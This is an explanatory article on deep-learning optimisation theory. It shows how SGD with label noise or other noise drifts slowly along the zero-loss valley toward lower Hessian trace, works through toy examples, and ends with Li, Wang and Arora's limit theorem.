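# How SGD drifts toward flatter minima after reaching zero training loss, and how the drift depends on learning rate and noise

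## What is a zero-loss valley, and why might SGD keep moving in it?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains a neural network by adjusting its parameters in many small steps, each computed from a small random sample of the training data. Modern networks usually have far more parameters than training examples, so a continuum of parameter settings fits the training data without error. These settings make up the zero-loss valley, written Γ. Theoretical work since about 2019 shows that, with a small step size and certain kinds of randomness, SGD keeps moving very slowly along the valley after reaching it, toward places where the loss surface curves less.

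### The training loss and the SGD step

Let w be the list of a model's D adjustable numbers, called its parameters or weights. Let fᵢ(w) be the model's output on the i-th of n training examples, and yᵢ the correct answer, or label. A loss function measures the error on each example. Most of the theory uses squared loss, ℓᵢ(w) = ½(fᵢ(w) − yᵢ)². The training loss L(w) is the average of the n losses, and under squared loss it is zero only when every output equals its label.

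Gradient descent lowers L by repeated small moves. The gradient ∇L(w) is the vector of slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so the method steps the opposite way:

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

The learning rate η multiplies the gradient and so sets the length of the step. Computing ∇L takes a pass through all the data, which is expensive. SGD avoids the expense by using L̂, the average loss over a minibatch of B examples, and it picks a new random minibatch for every step:

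w ← w − η ∇L̂(w)

The batch size, B, usually ranges from 32 to 512, according to *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016). The minibatch gradient equals the full gradient plus a random error, called the gradient noise, which averages to zero over all possible minibatches.

### Why the exact fits form a surface

Each training example imposes one equation, fᵢ(w) = yᵢ, on the network's D parameters. Each equation normally removes one dimension, so n examples leave a zero-loss valley of dimension D − n. For example, a network with a million parameters and one output, trained on 10,000 examples, would have a valley of 990,000 dimensions.

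Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved this count for models that depend smoothly on their parameters. If any exact fit exists, the exact fits form a smooth surface of dimension D − n, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the labels. Cooper also showed that an exact fit exists, for a suitable smooth activation function, once the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples. When the model has k outputs per example, each example supplies k equations and the dimension falls to D − kn, as Cooper states in *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020). Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, avoid changing the labels by assuming that the n gradients ∇fᵢ are linearly independent at every point of Γ, so that no equation is redundant, even to first order.

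Parameter settings in the same valley can give quite different outputs on new inputs. In *Don't Stop Me Yet*, Jacobsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026) sampled many exact fits of a small network to seven data points. The curves all pass through the seven points but differ from one another elsewhere.

The smallest useful case has two parameters, u and v, and one training example. The model's output is f = u·v and the target is 1, so the loss is L = ½(uv − 1)². With D = 2 and n = 1, the valley is a one-dimensional curve, the hyperbola uv = 1, with one branch where u and v are both positive and another where both are negative. The points (1, 1), (2, ½) and (4, ¼) all fit perfectly. This case also shows why Cooper's proviso about a small change to the labels is needed. With a target of 0, the exact fits would be the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin and so do not form a smooth curve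 there. Changing the target to 0.001 turns them into a smooth hyperbola.

Practical networks meet these assumptions only partly. Many use activation functions with a kink. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, a loss based on the probability that the model gives to the correct class, and its gradient vanishes on every example only as the weights grow without limit (Zhang, Yang and Tu, 2026, *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*). There is still good evidence for something like a valley. Wei and Schwab (2019), in *How Noise Affects the Hessian Spectrum in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, trained two image classifiers on the CIFAR-10 data set with a variant of cross-entropy that has a minimum at finite weights. At many points during training, they took the current weights and ran full gradient descent, which has no noise, until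 the loss fell below about 0.005. They then measured the loss at ten points on the straight line between each neighbouring pair of solutions. After the first few passes through the data, it stayed close to zero along the whole chain, which had 2,700 solutions for one network and 4,020 for the other. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, a review by Huang and Deng (2026), treats connected sets of minima as typical for models with many spare parameters.

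### Measuring curvature along the valley

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. After a small displacement s from a point of Γ, the loss rises from zero to about ½ sᵀHs. The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures along a set of mutually perpendicular directions, so the loss climbs steeply in directions with large eigenvalues.

For squared loss the Hessian takes a simple form on the valley. Differentiating ½(fᵢ − yᵢ)² twice gives ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ plus a term with the factor fᵢ − yᵢ, and that factor is zero on Γ. What remains is

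H = average over i of ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ

Under the independence condition, this matrix has n positive eigenvalues and D − n zero eigenvalues, which agrees with Cooper's theorem. The trace of H, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, equals the average of ‖∇fᵢ‖². Sharpness, defined as this trace, therefore measures how strongly the model's outputs on the training examples change when the weights change slightly.

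In the two-parameter example ∇f = (v, u), so H has rows (v², 1) and (1, u²) and its trace is u² + v². The trace is 2 at (1, 1), 4.25 at (2, ½), and slightly more than 16 at (4, ¼). All three points fit equally well, but moving 0.1 straight out of the valley raises the loss to about 0.011 at (1, 1) and 0.022 at (2, ½). Mulayoff and Michaeli (2020), in *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks*, found the flattest fits for a product of any number of weights. (Their loss lacks the factor ½, so their curvatures are twice as large.) All weights have the same magnitude in these fits, and each connected valley contains exactly one such fit.

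All points on the curve uv = 1 compute the same function, though they differ in sharpness. Other models have valleys in which both the function and the sharpness vary. In a model that is linear in its parameters, the vectors ∇fᵢ do not depend on w, so H is the same everywhere and no part of the valley is flatter than another. A bias toward low curvature can therefore matter only where the model is nonlinear in its weights.

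Researchers condense the Hessian into one number in several ways, and three of them recur in this literature. "Sharpness" without further qualification will mean the trace. The log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the non-zero eigenvalues. It leaves out the zeros, because an ordinary determinant would vanish everywhere on Γ. The largest eigenvalue describes only the steepest direction, and it matters for stability, since gradient descent cannot settle at a point where it exceeds 2/η. In the two-parameter example all three agree about which points are flatter, because only one eigenvalue differs from zero. With two non-zero eigenvalues they can part company, as three invented cases show:

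| Non-zero eigenvalues | Trace | Log-determinant | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 5 | 1.39 | 4 |
| 5.5 and 0.1 | 5.6 | −0.60 | 5.5 |
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 2.20 | 3 |

A different row is flattest under each measure, so the claim that SGD "prefers flat minima" is incomplete unless it specifies the measure. Which measure decreases as SGD moves along the valley depends on the noise.

### Directions and noise

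At any point of Γ, the tangent directions run along the valley, where the loss does not change, and correspond to the zero eigenvalues of H. The normal directions are perpendicular to these, lead out of the valley, and correspond to the positive eigenvalues. At the point (2, ½), for example, the tangent direction is (2, −½) and the normal direction is (½, 2).

The noise covariance Σ is a D × D matrix that describes how large the gradient noise is in each direction. For a unit vector s, the variance of the noise along s is sᵀΣs. Three kinds of noise matter most.

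- Minibatch noise comes from the random choice of examples. Its covariance is 1/B times the covariance of the individual gradients ∇ℓᵢ across the data set, so doubling the batch size halves it.
- Label noise is a fresh random error that the experimenter adds to the training label at every step. On the valley, for squared loss with one output, it makes Σ proportional to H.
- Isotropic noise has equal strength in every direction, which makes Σ a multiple of the identity matrix.

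With squared loss, minibatch noise vanishes on Γ because each individual gradient, ∇ℓᵢ = (fᵢ − yᵢ)∇fᵢ, is zero there, while label noise and isotropic noise persist. Many papers nonetheless assume that minibatch noise also has a covariance proportional to H near the end of training. Zhang and colleagues found that this is only roughly true in trained networks. The covariance and H have nearly the same principal directions, but in layers trained on cross-entropy the noise grows more than proportionally with curvature.

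### Where the interest in flat minima comes from

The idea that flat solutions are good predates this theory. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994) and at greater length in *Flat Minima* (1997), defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays approximately constant. They argued that a flat solution should overfit less because its weights can be written with fewer digits than a sharp solution's, so the model takes fewer bits to describe. They built an algorithm to search for such regions and tested it on a noisy classification problem where the lowest possible test error is 9.27 per cent. Their ten networks exceeded that minimum by at most 0.25 percentage points, compared with 1.10 to 1.37 points for ten ordinary networks. Two decades later, Keskar and colleagues revived the subject by training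 six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of a tenth of the training set. The large batches gave lower test accuracy on all six, by about five percentage points in the worst case, and led to solutions between about 9 and 220 times as sharp, measured by how far the loss can rise within a small box around the solution. Keskar and colleagues proposed that the noise of small batches pushes the weights out of sharp basins and into flatter ones.

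That link between flatness and accuracy has since become much less certain. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) found in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* that common regularisation methods, such as weight decay and data augmentation, often lead to sharper solutions that still predict better. SGD may therefore move toward the flatter parts of a valley even if they don't give better predictions.

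### The puzzle

Keskar's explanation relies on jumps from one basin to another, so it does not apply at small learning rates. Li and colleagues note that, under general conditions, the number of steps needed for such a jump should grow at least as fast as e^(1/η), which is about 10⁴³ at η = 0.01. They also cite experiments in which a small learning rate generalises as well as a large one if training runs longer. If noise is responsible for this generalisation, it must act within a single valley.

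Li and colleagues write that a steady movement toward lower sharpness "seems impossible" at first glance, since the gradient is zero on Γ and the noise averages to zero. Suppose the two-parameter model is at (2, ½) and we add an error δ to the target, equally likely to be +0.1 or −0.1. The gradient of ½(uv − 1 − δ)² at this point is −δ(v, u), so with η = 0.01 the weights move by (0.0005, 0.002) or by exactly the opposite amount. Both moves are normal to the valley, and the next steps tend to pull the weights back in, so one would expect SGD to jitter across the valley at the same spot forever. Isotropic noise does have a tangent component, but it favours neither direction along the curve, so one would expect a random walk.

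Yet SGD can move along the valley, as Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) showed in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*. They trained small two-layer networks to fit a curve through a handful of points. Plain SGD stopped at the first exact fit it reached, and different random starting weights gave visibly different curves. With label noise, SGD quickly brought the training error close to zero, then moved along the valley for much longer. The fitted curve shortened to a length of about 4.3, compared with about 5.2 without label noise. Movement across the valley settles within roughly 1/η steps, while movement along it takes roughly 1/η², which for η = 0.01 means hundreds of steps against tens of thousands. The weights drift along the valley because they make small excursions out of it, where the slope differs slightly from what a single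 fixed Hessian would predict.

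## How can noise that averages to zero push the weights one way?

The answer lies in the square of the displacement. Noise moves the weights out of the valley on one side as often as on the other, so the displacement averages to zero. Its square does not, and the slope along the valley depends on the square. A loss with only two parameters shows how this works:

L(x, y) = ½ h(y) x²

Here h is any positive function of y. The loss is zero wherever x = 0, so the valley is the y-axis. The parameter x measures distance from the valley, and y measures position along it. At x = 0, the curvature is h(y) in the x direction and zero in the y direction, so the sharpness is h(y). The valley is narrow where h is large.

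### Fast motion across the valley

The slope in the x direction is h·x, so each step pulls x toward zero by ηh·x. Label noise adds a random kick. On the valley its covariance is Σ = cH, where the number c sets its strength, so the noise has variance c·h along x and none along y. One step of SGD is therefore

x ← (1 − ηh) x + η√(ch) ε

where ε is a fresh random number with mean 0 and variance 1. This is the discrete form of an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a pull toward a centre. The pull shrinks the spread of x by a fixed proportion at every step and the kicks widen it by a fixed amount, so the two come into balance. If x has variance V before a step, it has variance (1 − ηh)²V + η²ch afterwards. Setting these equal gives

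V = ηc / (2 − ηh) ≈ ηc/2 when ηh is small

Under label noise, steeper walls produce both stronger kicks and a stronger pull back toward the valley floor, and the two effects cancel. The parameter x therefore fluctuates over the same width, about √(ηc/2), in the narrow and wide parts of the valley. Each step removes a fraction ηh of any displacement, so x reaches this steady state in about 1/(ηh) steps.

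### Slow motion along the valley

The slope in the y direction is ½h′(y)x², where h′ is the derivative of h. Since x² is never negative, the loss always rises toward larger h, whichever side of the valley the weights are on. Descent moves y the other way, toward smaller h. Once x has settled, x² averages ηc/2, the slope averages ηc·h′(y)/4, and the average change in y per step is

−η²c·h′(y)/4

One factor of η is the learning rate itself. The other comes from the variance of x, which is also proportional to η.

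For example, if h = 1 + y², the noise strength c is 1 and y starts at 2, the curvature starts at 5. Since h′ = 2y, y changes by −η²y/2 per step on average. It therefore shrinks by a constant proportion, halving about every 1.39/η² steps.

| Learning rate η | Steps for x to settle | Typical size of x | Change in y per step at y = 2 | Steps for y to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20 | 0.07 | −0.0001 | 14,000 |
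| 0.001 | 200 | 0.022 | −0.000001 | 1.4 million |

At η = 0.01, a single kick moves x by about 0.022, more than 200 times as far as the average step moves y, but the kicks in x cancel over time while the steps in y add up.

Without noise, y moves only briefly on the same landscape. Suppose descent starts at x = 0.5 and y = 2. The slope along the valley lowers y by about 0.05 while x shrinks to zero, and then both stop. Label noise keeps x² above zero on average, so y continues to fall.

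Because x changes much faster than y, we can treat x as settled while y moves. The difference in speed grows as η falls. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) gives the same two time scales, about 1/η and 1/η² steps, for SGD and for Adam, a method that rescales each parameter's step.

The separation can fail in a direction with very low curvature. With a curvature of 0.01 and η = 0.01, for example, x would need about 10,000 steps to settle, nearly as long as y takes to halve. The argument of Blanc and colleagues therefore requires η to be well below the smallest positive eigenvalue of H. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) removed that requirement in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* by showing that directions of very low curvature, where the fluctuations have not yet settled, contribute little to the error.

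### A model that produces this noise

With h = 1 + y², the loss above is the squared loss of a model that has output f = x√(1 + y²) and trains on a single example with target 0. Its loss is ½f² = ½(1 + y²)x².

Now perturb the target at every step by a fresh error δ, equally likely to be +1 or −1. The gradient of ½(f − δ)² is (f − δ)∇f, so the noise is −δ∇f, with

∇f = (√(1 + y²), xy/√(1 + y²))

On the valley, x is zero, so the second component vanishes. The noise has variance 1 + y² along x and zero along y, which equals H with c = 1. Off the valley, the noise has a small component along y. This component does not bias the motion, because the new δ is independent of the current x and averages to zero. With a batch of B examples and label errors of variance σ², the noise strength becomes c = σ²/B, so larger batches weaken the drift.

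### An exact check

We can check this reasoning exactly with the model f = u·v and target 1. At (u, v) = (2, ½), with η = 0.01 and target errors of ±0.1, the two possible steps are exact opposites, but both lower the imbalance u² − v² from 3.75 to 3.74999625.

Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, gives the identity behind this. If r = uv − 1 − δ is the error that enters a step, including the noise δ, then the step changes the imbalance to

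(1 − η²r²)(u² − v²)

The change in the imbalance depends on r only through r², so errors of either sign shrink the imbalance. Descent in infinitely small steps would leave the imbalance unchanged, so returning to the valley does not restore it. The weights end up slightly closer to (1, 1), the flattest fit on that branch. With errors of ±0.1, the imbalance halves in about 690,000 steps, and the trace drops from 4.25 to about 2.74. This is much slower than in the first example because the noise variance is 0.01 instead of 1.

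Hofmann also calculated the average rate near the flattest point, η²σ²/(1 − η) per step for target noise of variance σ². Simulations with σ between 0.01 and 0.08 matched this rate closely. With σ = 0 and a learning rate below the stability limit, the error r decays to zero and the imbalance stays at whatever value it has reached.

A similar identity holds in a larger model, a network whose output is a product of two layers of trainable weights, which Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*. Label noise makes each neuron's second-layer weight oscillate, and each oscillation reduces the squared length of the neuron's first-layer weights by the square of the oscillation's size, apart from a small correction. They proved that, for wide networks and very small learning rates, this shrinkage brings every neuron out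 of the initial phase in which its weights hardly move. This takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(σ²η²), the same dependence on noise and learning rate as in the two-parameter examples.

### The general form

In a network with many parameters, let w be a point of the valley Γ and s a small displacement from it. The gradient at w + s is approximately

∇L(w + s) ≈ Hs + ½ ∇³L[s, s]

The third derivative ∇³L describes how the Hessian changes from place to place, and the brackets mean that the displacement enters twice. The term Hs pulls the weights back toward the valley. It has no component along a tangent direction t, because H is zero in that direction. The component of the other term along t is

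½ sᵀ(∂ₜH)s

where ∂ₜH is the rate at which the Hessian changes as one moves along t. In the two-parameter loss this expression is ½h′(y)x².

To average it, one needs the covariance S of the fluctuations. Yaida (2018), in *Fluctuation-dissipation relations for stochastic gradient descent*, derived a general balance between the noise that spreads the weights and the slope that pulls them back. It assumes only that the distribution of the weights has stopped changing. It holds for discrete steps and for noise of any distribution, so it does not require replacing SGD by a continuous random process. Applied to the settled motion across a valley, for small η, it reads

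HS + SH = ηΣ

With label noise Σ = cH, and the solution is S = (ηc/2)P, where P is the matrix that keeps the normal part of a vector and removes the tangent part. The fluctuations have the same width in every normal direction, as they had at every point of the two-parameter valley. Each normal curvature therefore counts equally in the average, and the slope along t becomes ¼ηc times the rate of change of the trace of H. The average motion per step is

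−(η²c/4) ∇ tr H, taken along the valley

Li and colleagues prove a limit theorem that makes this argument rigorous as η goes to zero. The theorem has the same coefficient of ¼, although their informal introduction gives ½. For the hyperbola uv = 1, the formula predicts that the imbalance shrinks by a fraction η²c per step, which agrees with Hofmann's identity.

The third-derivative term also has components across the valley, but these only shift the centre of the fluctuations by an amount proportional to η, at which point the restoring slope balances them. Along the valley there is no restoring slope, so even a very small average slope eventually moves the weights a long way.

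Damian and colleagues express the result as a decomposition. The weights at any step equal a point on a smooth path, plus an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck fluctuation, plus a small remainder. The smooth path is the one that noise-free gradient descent would follow on a modified loss, which for small η is

L + (ηc/4) tr H

The trace therefore acts as an implicit regulariser, because SGD lowers it along the valley even though it isn't a term in the loss. If the noise covariance Σ is not proportional to H, the fluctuations have different widths in different directions, and another quantity takes the place of the trace. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) describes a solvable model in which the drift can lead to much sharper solutions.

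### The regulariser in terms of the model's outputs

Blanc and colleagues reached the same drift from the outputs of the model instead of the Hessian. Their regulariser is the mean squared length of the output gradients,

R(w) = average over i of ‖∇fᵢ(w)‖²

To see how SGD lowers R, consider one example after a displacement s from the valley. The output is now wrong by about ∇fᵢ·s, and the gradient of the output has changed from ∇fᵢ to about ∇fᵢ + ∇²fᵢ s. The gradient of the loss on this example is the product of the two:

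(∇fᵢ·s)(∇fᵢ + ∇²fᵢ s)

The part along ∇fᵢ is normal to the valley, and the restoring slope counteracts it. The remaining part, (∇fᵢ·s)∇²fᵢ s, can point along the valley. Averaging over fluctuations of variance ηc/2 in each normal direction turns it into (ηc/2)∇²fᵢ∇fᵢ, which equals the gradient of (ηc/4)‖∇fᵢ‖². Averaging over the data then gives the gradient of (ηc/4)R. SGD with label noise therefore performs a second, much slower descent on R while keeping the training error near zero.

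On the valley, R equals the trace of H, because the error term (fᵢ − yᵢ)∇²fᵢ in each example's Hessian vanishes at zero loss. Blanc and colleagues write the loss without the factor ½, which doubles the Hessian and makes the trace 2R. This constant factor changes the speed of the drift but not its direction.

Away from the valley, the equality is only approximate. Damian and colleagues show that the matrix (fᵢ − yᵢ)∇²fᵢ, averaged over the data, has norm at most √(2ρL), where ρ limits how fast the output gradients can change. With ρ = 1 and a loss of 0.0001, this matrix changes the curvature in any direction by at most about 0.014.

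The regulariser R sometimes has a simple meaning, as in matrix sensing, where the task is to recover an unknown matrix from weighted sums of its entries. Blanc and colleagues wrote the matrix as UUᵀ and trained U. For random measurements of a d × d matrix, R is on average 2(d + 1) times the sum of the squared entries of U. That sum equals the nuclear norm of UUᵀ, and minimising it tends to produce low-rank matrices. They tested this on a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 with 2,500 measurements. Training error fell quickly to zero with and without label noise, but only the runs with label noise went on to recover the matrix, and the extra time they needed to do so scaled as 1/η².

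Their theorem for general smooth networks covers only behaviour near a zero-loss point. Label-noise SGD leaves the neighbourhood of that point if R has a slope along the valley there. Otherwise it stays close for at least the period the analysis covers, which is shorter than the full 1/η² steps.

### A derivation for noise that follows the Hessian

Wei and Schwab obtained the result independently of the label-noise setting. They approximated the loss near a valley by

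L = ½ Σᵢ θᵢ²λᵢ

where the θᵢ are displacements in the normal directions and each curvature λᵢ depends on the position along the valley. This is the two-parameter loss with several copies of x, each with its own h. They assumed that minibatch noise has a covariance proportional to H and applied Yaida's balance to each θᵢ². For batches of S examples, much smaller than the data set, the variance of each θᵢ comes out at about η/2S. The trace then falls on average by

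(η²/4S) ‖∇ tr H‖²

per step, with the gradient again taken along the valley. The formula agrees with the label-noise result if c = 1/S.

Wei and Schwab tested the predicted dependence on η in a four-parameter loss designed to keep the slope of the trace constant over the run. At each learning rate, they let the fluctuations settle for 1,000 steps, then measured the change in the trace over the next 1,000. The change was proportional to η². In their two CIFAR-10 classifiers, the estimated trace also fell on average along the chain of low-loss solutions. Those runs used a learning rate of 0.1 and momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. The small-step calculation doesn't cover these conditions, so the runs support it only loosely.

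Wei and Schwab's calculation assumes that the noise persists and follows the Hessian. Minibatch noise meets this assumption only roughly in trained classifiers, and not at all on the valley under squared loss.

### Why only changes in curvature matter

The formula for the drift contains h′ but not h, so if h were constant, y would not drift at all, however steep the valley's walls. Replacing h = 1 + y² with h = 10 + y² in the worked example makes the valley much steeper, and at y = 2 and η = 0.01, x settles in about 7 steps instead of 20. But the variance of x hardly changes and h′ stays the same, so y still takes close to 14,000 steps to halve.

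A model that is linear in its parameters is in this position everywhere, so the fluctuations across its valley have no effect. Blanc and colleagues also found no regularising effect, in theory or in experiments, for ReLU networks with only one trainable layer of weights. The ReLU activation outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so such a network is piecewise linear in its trainable weights.

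The individual curvatures can also vary without causing a drift. Consider a valley with two normal directions,

L = ½(2 + y)x₁² + ½(2 − y)x₂²

for y between −2 and 2. Moving toward larger y steepens one wall and flattens the other by the same amount, so the trace is 4 everywhere. Under label noise x₁² and x₂² have nearly the same average, and their pushes on y cancel to leading order in η. The largest eigenvalue, 2 + |y|, is lowest at y = 0, yet no drift of order η² leads there. In the same way, Wei and Schwab's formula gives zero wherever the trace has no slope along the valley, even if its eigenvalues do.

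The drift also depends only on the slope of h at the current position. Suppose h had a shallow dip at y = 0 and a deeper one at y = 10, with a ridge between them. Label-noise SGD starting at y = 2, on the near side of the ridge, would settle in the shallow dip, because h would have to rise before the weights could reach the deeper one. Huang and Deng therefore caution against treating the effect as a universal pull toward the flattest available minimum. Which flat region the weights reach depends on the model and on where they enter the valley.

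## What did Li, Wang and Arora prove about small learning rates?

The drift formula −(η²c/4) ∇ tr H gives the average step near one point of the valley. It comes from expanding the loss around that point, so it becomes unreliable once the weights have moved far enough for the Hessian to change. Li, Wang and Arora analyzed SGD's whole path along the valley. They proved that the path approaches a continuous random motion as η goes to zero, and they derived the equation of that motion for any noise covariance Σ. For label noise, the random part vanishes, and the weights move along the valley in the direction that decreases tr H fastest.

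### Time in units of 1/η² steps

Each SGD step moves the weights by −η∇L plus random noise with covariance η²Σ. The noise is independent across steps, so after k steps the covariances add up to kη²Σ. Along the valley, where nothing pulls the weights back, this spread stays the same size as η shrinks only if k grows as 1/η². The drift also takes on the order of 1/η² steps, because each step adds an amount proportional to η². Over only 1/η steps, both the spread and the drift vanish as η goes to zero, so SGD behaves like plain gradient descent and stops when it reaches Γ.

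Li and colleagues therefore measure time as t = kη². At η = 0.001, one unit of time is a million steps. In these units a continuous approximation to SGD is

dX = −(1/η) ∇L(X) dt + Σ(X)^½ dW

Here W is Brownian motion, the continuous limit of a random walk, and Σ^½ is the matrix whose square is Σ. The noise now has a fixed strength, while the pull toward the valley grows without bound as η falls. The same term also contains the drift, which stays finite, so a proof has to separate the two. In the two-parameter loss ½h(y)x², the fluctuation x has a size of about √η. The slope across the valley is therefore proportional to √η, and dividing it by η gives a quantity that grows without bound as η falls. The slope along the valley is proportional to x², and so to η, and dividing it by η gives a finite velocity.

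### The map Φ

To do this, Li and colleagues track a projection Φ of the weights onto the valley Γ. Gradient flow is gradient descent in infinitely small steps, without noise. For any point w near Γ, Φ(w) is the point on Γ where gradient flow from w comes to rest. If w already lies on Γ, then Φ(w) = w. Wei and Schwab approximated Φ in their experiment by running noise-free descent from many points of a training run.

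For the model f = u·v with target 1, gradient flow leaves the imbalance u² − v² unchanged, so Φ(u, v) is the point with the same imbalance on the same branch of the hyperbola uv = 1. The label-noise step from (2, ½) to (2.0005, 0.502) moves the weights by about 0.002, nearly all of it across the valley, but moves Φ along the hyperbola by only about 0.0000009, toward (1, 1). Tracking Φ therefore removes most of the back-and-forth motion and leaves the drift along the valley.

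The next step is to find how Φ(X) changes as X moves randomly. For a smooth path, the chain rule needs only the first derivatives of Φ. A random path requires a correction, because its squared displacement over a short time dt averages Σ dt, which is as large as dt itself. Itô's rule, the chain rule for random motion, includes it:

dΦ(X) = −(1/η) ∂Φ ∇L dt + ∂Φ Σ^½ dW + ½ ∂²Φ[Σ] dt

Here ∂Φ is the matrix of first derivatives of Φ, and ∂²Φ[Σ] is the sum of its second derivatives weighted by the entries of Σ. The term with 1/η is exactly zero, so it does not diverge as η shrinks. Gradient flow takes all points on one path to the same endpoint, so Φ is constant along the path and its derivative in the direction −∇L is zero. This means ∂Φ∇L = 0 at every point near the valley, not only on it.

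The remaining terms contain no η. As η goes to zero, X stays ever closer to Γ, so X and Φ(X) become the same point Y, and the equation closes:

dY = ∂Φ(Y) Σ(Y)^½ dW + ½ ∂²Φ(Y)[Σ(Y)] dt

For the loss ½h(y)x², the drift comes from the second derivative of Φ. Along gradient flow, y changes by h′x/(2h) for each unit of change in x, so a flow that starts at a small distance x from the valley ends about h′x²/(4h) lower in y. The second derivative of this endpoint with respect to x is −h′/(2h). Label noise has variance ch in the x direction, and half the product of the two is −ch′/4 per unit of time, or −η²ch′/4 per step. This matches the drift derived earlier from the balance between kicks and restoring slope. The fluctuations don't need to be averaged separately, because the second derivative of Φ already accounts for their return to the valley.

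### Katzenberger's theorem

This argument is informal in two places. It replaces SGD with a continuous process, and it treats X and Φ(X) as equal. A proof for a general class of processes already existed in probability theory. Katzenberger (1991), in *Solutions of a Stochastic Differential Equation Forced Onto a Manifold*, studied random processes pulled very strongly toward a surface. The pull keeps them close to the surface, and any limiting process must stay on it. Katzenberger gave conditions under which such limits exist and a stochastic integral equation that they satisfy. Parsons and Rogers (2015), in *Dimension reduction for stochastic dynamical systems forced onto a manifold*, developed a constructive method for the same kind of problem, with examples from theoretical biology.

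Li and colleagues showed, without first approximating SGD by a continuous process, that it is a process of Katzenberger's type. They track two running totals. The first, which multiplies the gradient, increases by η at every step and reaches about t/η by time t, so it grows without bound as η falls. The second adds up the random noise from each step, which is proportional to η, and approaches Brownian motion by the central limit theorem. The result therefore holds for ordinary discrete steps, and the noise need not be Gaussian.

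If the weights begin away from the valley, SGD takes about 1/η steps to approach it, a fraction of the run that becomes negligible as η shrinks. The limiting path therefore has a jump, since it is off the valley at t = 0 and on it at every later time. Li and colleagues remove the jump by subtracting the initial gradient-flow path from the SGD path and adding back the flow's endpoint, Φ of the starting weights.

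Katzenberger's theorem left two gaps. It expresses the limit through the derivatives of Φ without relating them to the loss, and Φ rarely has an explicit formula. It also stops the process at the boundary of a chosen bounded region, and convergence then requires the exit times to converge too, which is difficult to prove for SGD. Li and colleagues closed the second gap with a version of the theorem whose conditions concern only the limiting motion. Closing the first required calculating the derivatives of Φ in terms of the loss.

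### The derivatives of Φ

On the valley Γ, ∂Φ is the projection onto the tangent directions. A small move along Γ changes Φ by the same amount, because gradient flow leaves every point of Γ where it is. If the weights instead move slightly in a direction perpendicular to Γ, gradient flow brings them back to almost the same point, so Φ is unchanged to first order.

The second derivatives follow from differentiating the identity ∂Φ∇L = 0 again. They involve the Hessian, the third derivatives of the loss, and the solution S of the equation

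HS + SH = Σ_N

where Σ_N is the part of the noise covariance that lies in the normal directions. Li and colleagues call the map from S to HS + SH the Lyapunov operator, and write its inverse as 𝓛⁻¹. The equation is Yaida's balance without the factor η, so 𝓛⁻¹(Σ_N) is the covariance of the settled fluctuations divided by η. In coordinates along the eigenvectors of H, the inverse divides the entry in row i and column j by λᵢ + λⱼ. For two normal directions with curvatures 4 and 1 and independent noise of variance 1 in each, S has the entries 1/8 and 1/2. The weights fluctuate more widely in the direction with the lower curvature.

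### The limit theorem

Split Σ on the valley into a tangent part Σ_T, a normal part Σ_N and a mixed part Σ_NT, which records any correlation between kicks across the valley and kicks along it. Let H† be the inverse of H on the normal directions, and let ∇³L[M] be the sum of the third derivatives of L weighted by the entries of a matrix M. Li and colleagues' main theorem concerns the equation

dY = Σ_T^½ dW − ½ H†∇³L[Σ_T] dt − ∂Φ∇³L[H†Σ_NT] dt − ½ ∂Φ∇³L[𝓛⁻¹(Σ_N)] dt

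which starts from Y(0) = Φ(w₀), where w₀ are the initial weights. If the assumptions below hold, then for any fixed time T the weights after T/η² steps converge in distribution to Y(T) as η goes to zero. In other words, the spread of outcomes over many runs approaches the spread of Y(T). A stronger version of the theorem gives the same convergence for the whole path up to T.

The four terms do different things:

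- Tangent noise, Σ_T^½ dW, is a random walk along the valley. If the noise along the valley has variance 1 and η = 0.01, the typical displacement after 10,000 steps is 1.
- Tangent noise compensation, −½ H†∇³L[Σ_T] dt, keeps the random walk on a valley that bends. If Γ is a circle of radius 1, a short straight step of length s along the tangent ends about s²/2 outside the circle, and this term pulls Y back by that amount. The steepness of the walls cancels out, so the term depends only on the noise and on the shape of Γ.
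- Mixed regularisation, −∂Φ∇³L[H†Σ_NT] dt, appears when kicks across the valley and along it are correlated. Suppose that, on the same circle, outward kicks tend to come with clockwise ones and inward kicks with anticlockwise ones. Gradient flow returns the weights along a radius, and a sideways kick of a given length covers a smaller angle outside the circle than inside it. The weights therefore creep anticlockwise.
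- Normal regularisation, −½ ∂Φ∇³L[𝓛⁻¹(Σ_N)] dt, is the drift caused by fluctuations across the valley. It moves the weights toward lower curvature, and the curvature in each direction counts in proportion to the variance of the fluctuations in that direction.

Only the last term depends on how steep the valley is. The others are the same for any loss with the same valley and the same noise on it. Any drift toward flat regions must therefore come from noise in the normal directions, and which regions SGD drifts toward depends on how that noise relates to H.

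### The case of label noise

With label noise Σ = cH, and H is zero in every tangent direction, so Σ has no tangent part and no mixed part. Only the normal regularisation survives. The fluctuations have the same width in every normal direction, as before, so 𝓛⁻¹(cH) is c/2 times the projection onto those directions. The term then reduces to the slope of the trace, and the equation becomes

dY/dt = −(c/4) ∇ tr H(Y), taken along the valley

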